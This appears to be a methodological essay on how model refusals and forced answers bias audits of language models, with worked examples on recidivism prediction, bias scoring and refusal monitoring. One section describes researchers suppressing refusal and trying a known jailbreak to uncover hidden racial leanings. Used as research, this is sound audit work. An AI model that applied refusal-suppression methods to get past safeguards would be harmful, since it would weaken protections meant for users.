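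For example, suppose a model refuses to answer for 40% of 500 defendants with violent charges and for none of 500 others. It says "yes" for 70% of the violent cases it answers and 40% of the rest. Dropping the refusals gives 51% "yes" overall (410 of 800). Weighting the two kinds of charge equally, as in the full group, gives 55%. This adjustment is right only if the model would have said "yes" as often for the violent cases it refused as for those it answered, which can't be confirmed from the recorded answers. In the questionnaire experiment, the researchers judged one model's missing answers to be random because they followed no visible pattern across questions, but such a check can't show whether the chance of an answer being missing depended on what it would have been.

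Recording why each answer is missing can help more. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection and others for reasons that might relate to infection. Treating only the results lost through carelessness as randomly missing gives a narrower range without assuming anything about the others.

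In the two-group example, suppose technical failures account for 12 of the 20 percentage points of non-answers in group A and 3 of the 5 in group B. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. The first three rows of this table do so, and the last two each show another assumption on its own.

| Assumption about the non-answers | Gap (A minus B) |
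| --- | --- |
| None | −4.5 to 20.5 points |
| Technical failures are unrelated to the answer | 3.5 to 14.7 points |
| All non-answers are unrelated to the answer | 10 points |
| The model declined only close calls, half of which would have been "yes" | 8 points |
| Every non-answer would have been "no" | 0.5 points |

The single modest assumption in the second row is enough to show that the model outputs "yes" more often for group A.

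That assumption needs checking, because blank replies are not always accidents. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models analyze literature and language, reports six blank replies from Claude Fable 5, each after three attempts. In a larger run with several versions of each question, 47 of Fable's replies failed, including every version of three questions, which suggests that the failures were not all random. A researcher asking about defendants could resend each failed prompt several times and treat the failure as technical only if it goes away.

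The LALA team scored every blank answer as zero. This makes sense in a test of skill, where a missing analysis doesn't help the user. But if a researcher codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, scoring a blank as zero counts it as a prediction that the defendant will not reoffend.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, drops refusals in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. With other variations, it runs 48 versions of the analysis. This is more careful than most studies, but filling in the most common answer tests only one extreme. In the example, it would count all of group A's non-answers as "yes" and give 68%, the top of the range, leaving the bottom untested.

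### When the experiment changes who gets an answer

When a bias test changes only a defendant's race, any difference in the answers should come from race. Dropping refusals can break this logic.

Suppose a model leans towards predicting that the same 500 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, whichever race the prompt states. It answers every question when the prompt describes the defendants as white, but refuses for 200 of those 500 when the prompt describes them as Black. The share of answers predicting reoffending is then 50% for the white versions and 37.5% (300 of 800) for the Black versions, so the model looks more lenient towards Black defendants even though its leaning is the same. Comparing only the 800 defendants with an answer in both versions removes this false difference, but leaves out the other 200.

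*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found uneven gaps of this kind in practice. The researchers repeated psychology experiments on how people judge evidence that supports or challenges their views. Four of the five models with a reasoning mode failed to respond in at least two of the studies. When any version of an experiment was missing at least 10% of its replies, the share missing usually differed between versions.

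In the recidivism experiment by Mallari and colleagues, refusals can't explain the models' over-prediction of reoffending and may have hidden some of it. The team reported the percentage of all defendants for whom a model answered "yes", which corresponds to p(1 − r), the bottom of the possible range, and even that figure was above the base rate. But the models refused more often for Black and Hispanic defendants, which lowers the figures for those groups and makes the comparison between races less reliable.

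Uneven refusal also distorts comparisons between models. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other text. One task, using a collection of COVID-19 research, was to choose which of two passages better answered a query. Claude Sonnet declined about 25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, while the other models never declined. Another 22% of Sonnet's replies were malformed. Dropping both refusals and malformed replies would mean comparing Sonnet on about half the material with most other models on nearly all of it. *JudgeSense* recorded the two separately, so readers can see the problem.

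### Bias tests that remove refusals

Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains little that a scoring tool can measure. *Refusal Is Not Scored* examines what this step removes.

The University of Cambridge researchers built two datasets of 360 replies each. The prompts described an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. The first dataset contains replies about how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting the person a room. The second contains replies about what action someone should take, for example over housing assistance. Three small open models each answered 60 prompts per dataset, and each prompt had two versions.

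All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused nothing.

| Dataset | Llama's refusals, North Korean prompts | Llama's refusals, American prompts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What action to take | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

The second ratio is smaller partly because prompts about Americans were already refused 55% of the time, so the ratio could not exceed 1.82 even if every prompt about North Koreans were refused. Removing the refusals left only two Llama replies about North Koreans in that dataset, far too few to show how the model writes about them.

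The team then put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven tools. Two were word lists, one was a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four were language models acting as judges. The next table shows how biased four of the tools rated replies about North Koreans in the first dataset, relative to replies about Americans. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Tool | Refusals removed | Refusals included |
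| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Three of the four ratios fell, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared less badly treated. Most refusals contain no biased words, and these tools score them as clean, which is the same mistake as counting every non-answer as "no". The toxicity classifier flagged no refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind, so their results barely differed between the nationalities.

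HurtLex appears to be the exception only because it splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, its ratio with refusals included drops from 1.18 to 0.77.

A better word list or judge probably wouldn't solve this, because each tool evaluates one reply at a time and the unequal treatment shows up only when replies are compared. The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals and in 10 of them named the refusal itself as a harm, but it couldn't detect that North Koreans got more refusals. Counting refusals by group reveals the gap, and the researchers recommend reporting that count alongside any bias in the completed answers.

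They also recommend a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer, since these can follow a different pattern. In the first dataset, such replies made up 28 of 160 scored answers about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Most came from Llama, which gave disclaimers at similar rates for both nationalities when it answered (45% and 41%). Much of the apparent difference in hedging therefore arose because Llama refused more often when asked about North Koreans.

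The refusal count also depended on which apostrophes the search matched. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second dataset, all in replies about North Koreans, contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the original search matched only the straight one. Missing them would have reduced the count from 91 to 71 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15, making a large gap look negligible.

The refusals come from one small model, and the prompts were designed to provoke bias. Llama may also have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. The refusal rates may therefore not hold elsewhere, but the results still show that a bias score can miss refusals entirely.

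### When a refusal passes for fairness

A fairness test can also reward non-answers directly. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, with "unknown" as an option. If the text mentions two people and gives no clue about which one did something wrong, "unknown" is the correct answer. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 declined in this way 98% of the time.

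That is a good result if the aim is to judge what users will see. It shows much less about what the model has learned, because a model with no leaning would get the same score as one with a strong leaning that it never states. The difference matters if the leaning affects other answers, such as a prediction about a defendant whose race appears in the prompt.

Himelstein and colleagues wrote 4,800 questions to look for such hidden leanings. Each asks which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. The ten open models they tested often refused to answer, so the researchers suppressed refusal and collected the answers.

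One question asked which person was a prisoner likely to reoffend, and the options differed only by race. With refusal suppressed, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" 460% more often than the 10% expected from an even split among ten groups, or in about 56% of its answers.

The team offers three reasons to think that suppressing refusal reveals existing leanings rather than creating new ones. The material used to suppress refusal contained nothing about social groups. Even without the suppression, the model's internal activity differed between the answers it later preferred and those it didn't. Llama's bias scores on BBQ also stayed broadly stable, with the score for appearance moving from 15.5 to 15.1.

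The BBQ check is weaker than it looks because suppression lowered Llama's refusal rate on the ambiguous questions only from 73% to 69%, so most of its answers were unlikely to change. When the team removed the "unknown" option, suppression cut refusals from 69% to 37%, and the answers showed more extreme bias. This condition is the most similar to the reoffending question, but the ordinary model gives few answers in it to compare with. The difference in internal activity is also hard to interpret because the preferred and rejected answers name different groups, which could itself produce different activity.

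Forcing a choice can also exaggerate a model's leaning. If a model gives one group a probability of 12% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, it only slightly favors that group, but it will choose that group every time if it always picks its most likely answer. An even split is also a debatable standard for this question, because recorded rearrest rates differ between groups. A model that favors one group may be repeating a stereotype, a statistic about arrests, or both.

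So the result is good evidence that Llama associates race with reoffending, but poor evidence of what it would ordinarily predict for the man charged with grand theft, because his age, charge and record would also influence the answer. The method used to get past a refusal can also introduce its own bias. When Himelstein and colleagues tried a known jailbreak on the same questions, two runs produced clearly different patterns of favored groups.

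### Checking forced answers against free ones

A gentler way to fill in missing answers is to ask each question twice. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this with factual questions. The model may decline to answer in the first pass, but the instructions for the second pass require an answer to every question.

For reoffending, the forced pass should include the defendants the model has already judged, to show whether the instruction to answer changes its predictions. Suppose the model freely answers for 800 people and says "yes" for 60% of them. If the forced pass gives 61% for the same 800 and most individual answers match, the forced answers for the other 200 are reasonable substitutes for the missing ones. If it gives 75%, the instruction has shifted the model towards "yes", and the 200 new answers are probably shifted in the same way. Even a close match doesn't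 prove that the new answers are unaffected, since the instruction may change predictions most for the people the model declined to judge.

### Forced probabilities

Many researchers skip written answers and calculate a risk score from the probabilities of two answer letters. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested this with 17 models and US Census data. The main task was to predict from ten facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With "above" as option A and "below" as option B, the score is:

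P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

Like the comparison of "yes" and "no" as first tokens, this formula ignores any probability that the model gives to a refusal.

To measure the scores' calibration, the team sorted people into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share who earned more than $50,000. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band. To measure how well the scores ranked people, the team used AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

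GPT-4o mini, a chat model, had an AUC of 0.85, better than the 0.79 for a simple statistical formula fitted to 1.5 million people. But its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.03 for the formula. In general, base models gave scores close to 50%, while chat models gave scores close to 0% or 100%, whatever the real uncertainty. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and the chat version was overconfident by 22.

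Asking for a probability in words and numbers worked better for most chat models. GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell to 0.05, and its AUC dropped only slightly, to 0.83. But the error for the chat version of Llama 3 70B fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, and for Yi 34B it rose from 0.19 to 0.22.

These models are old and were tested on predicting income, but the results suggest a problem for forced predictions of reoffending. Existing tools are wrong about a third of the time for the Broward defendants, so a model that scores most of them near 0% or 100% must be overconfident. Calibration can also differ by race. The chat version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income.

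### Other prediction tasks

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, without giving them any solved examples. The datasets covered subjects ranging from heart disease to taxi rides, but not recidivism. The prompt offered two options and required a single letter, so the results can't show how often the models would have declined to answer.

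All four models ranked people well by income, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.88, but none did better than guessing on a German dataset of credit risk (0.44 to 0.50). Success on one outcome was also a poor guide to success on another in the same dataset, so a model that predicts a defendant's employment well may predict rearrest badly. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUC.

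Ren and colleagues found a different calibration problem from the one in the Census study. In many tasks, a model's scores were consistently too high or too low, even when it ranked people well. Suppose a model gives an average risk of 70% to defendants of whom 45% are arrested again. Its ranking might still help a probation office choose whom to supervise first. But if a researcher counts every score above 50% as a "yes", the model will predict far too many rearrests. The researcher could rescale the scores using known outcomes for a sample of similar defendants.

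Models that gave everyone similar scores tended to rank people poorly, so a narrow spread was a useful warning. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. When Lowe and colleagues asked the same model about Washington defendants one at a time, its scores had no spread because it predicted that nobody would reoffend. A model with widely spread scores can still be seriously overconfident, even if it ranks people well.

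More recent models still change their answers when a researcher rewords the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model judge agreed with itself when given the same instructions twice and when given two different wordings, then subtracted one rate from the other to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points for yes-or-no questions about facts and 18 points for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Coherence still had the largest loss when the team reduced the ratings to two categories, so the longer scale does not fully explain it. If predictions about defendants behave similarly, a stated probability may need testing with more wordings than a forced choice between lettered answers, though it may be better calibrated.

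A forced answer can also be stable and wrong, as with the simulated jurors that consistently gave ambiguous evidence too little weight.

### Refusals that change from week to week

A refusal rate may not hold for long. Every two weeks, Dai and colleagues' monitoring system, AI Watchman, gives chat models the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages to repeat. In September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

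Refusal rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. The researchers note that both subjects were in the news, but they can't show that this was the cause. They also collected only about ten pages per topic, and the rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two pages.

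To find out whether such jumps were real, the researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused the "Abortion" page 88 times and failed to repeat it properly the other 12. GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular monitoring, but it refused that page in 75 of the 100 new runs. At that rate, a single run would still produce an answer one time in four. A change from answer to refusal can therefore be chance, and one run per page isn't enough to tell whether the model has changed.

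Over the monitoring period, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes repeated 173 pages, about 5.5% of the total. GPT-5 did so for 62 pages and DeepSeek's model, prompted in English, for only 7. A study of defendants that runs each prompt once would record such borderline cases as firm refusals or firm answers. Running the same prompts later could give a different refusal rate for each racial group, even if the developer had changed nothing.

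### A procedure for reporting

These steps would let readers see how much a study's findings depend on missing or forced answers.

1. Publish the exact prompt, including any system prompt, assigned role or text placed at the start of the reply. Give the model's version, its settings and the dates of every run. List the prompts that failed before the final one too, since a role added to overcome refusals is part of the result.

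2. Sort all replies by kind and publish the counts for each group. The following counts are invented, and they match the earlier example.

| Reply | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain "yes" | 390 | 435 |
| Hedged "yes" | 90 | 40 |
| Plain "no" | 270 | 440 |
| Hedged "no" | 50 | 35 |
| Ethical refusal | 30 | 5 |
| Statement of impossibility | 40 | 10 |
| Policy refusal or no reason given | 10 | 5 |
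| Technical failure | 120 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

3. Check a sample by hand, including replies that the program did not flag as refusals. A hand check of flagged replies alone would never have found the curly apostrophes.

4. Report the share of "yes" among answers, then the full range for each group and for the gap between them. Add assumptions one at a time, with the reason for each and the range that results. Do the same for accuracy, where the lowest figure treats every missing prediction as wrong and the highest treats every one as right.

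5. Ask about the same defendants in several forms. At a minimum, use a yes-or-no question, a request for a probability, and a version that lets the model decline. Give each form more than one wording, and repeat one wording unchanged to measure random variation.

6. Keep forced answers in a separate column from free ones. Show how far the two agree for defendants who have both, and check stated probabilities against the arrest records.

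7. Rerun a random sample of prompts on a later date, along with any borderline cases. About 100 runs of a single prompt will estimate its chance of refusal to within 10 percentage points.
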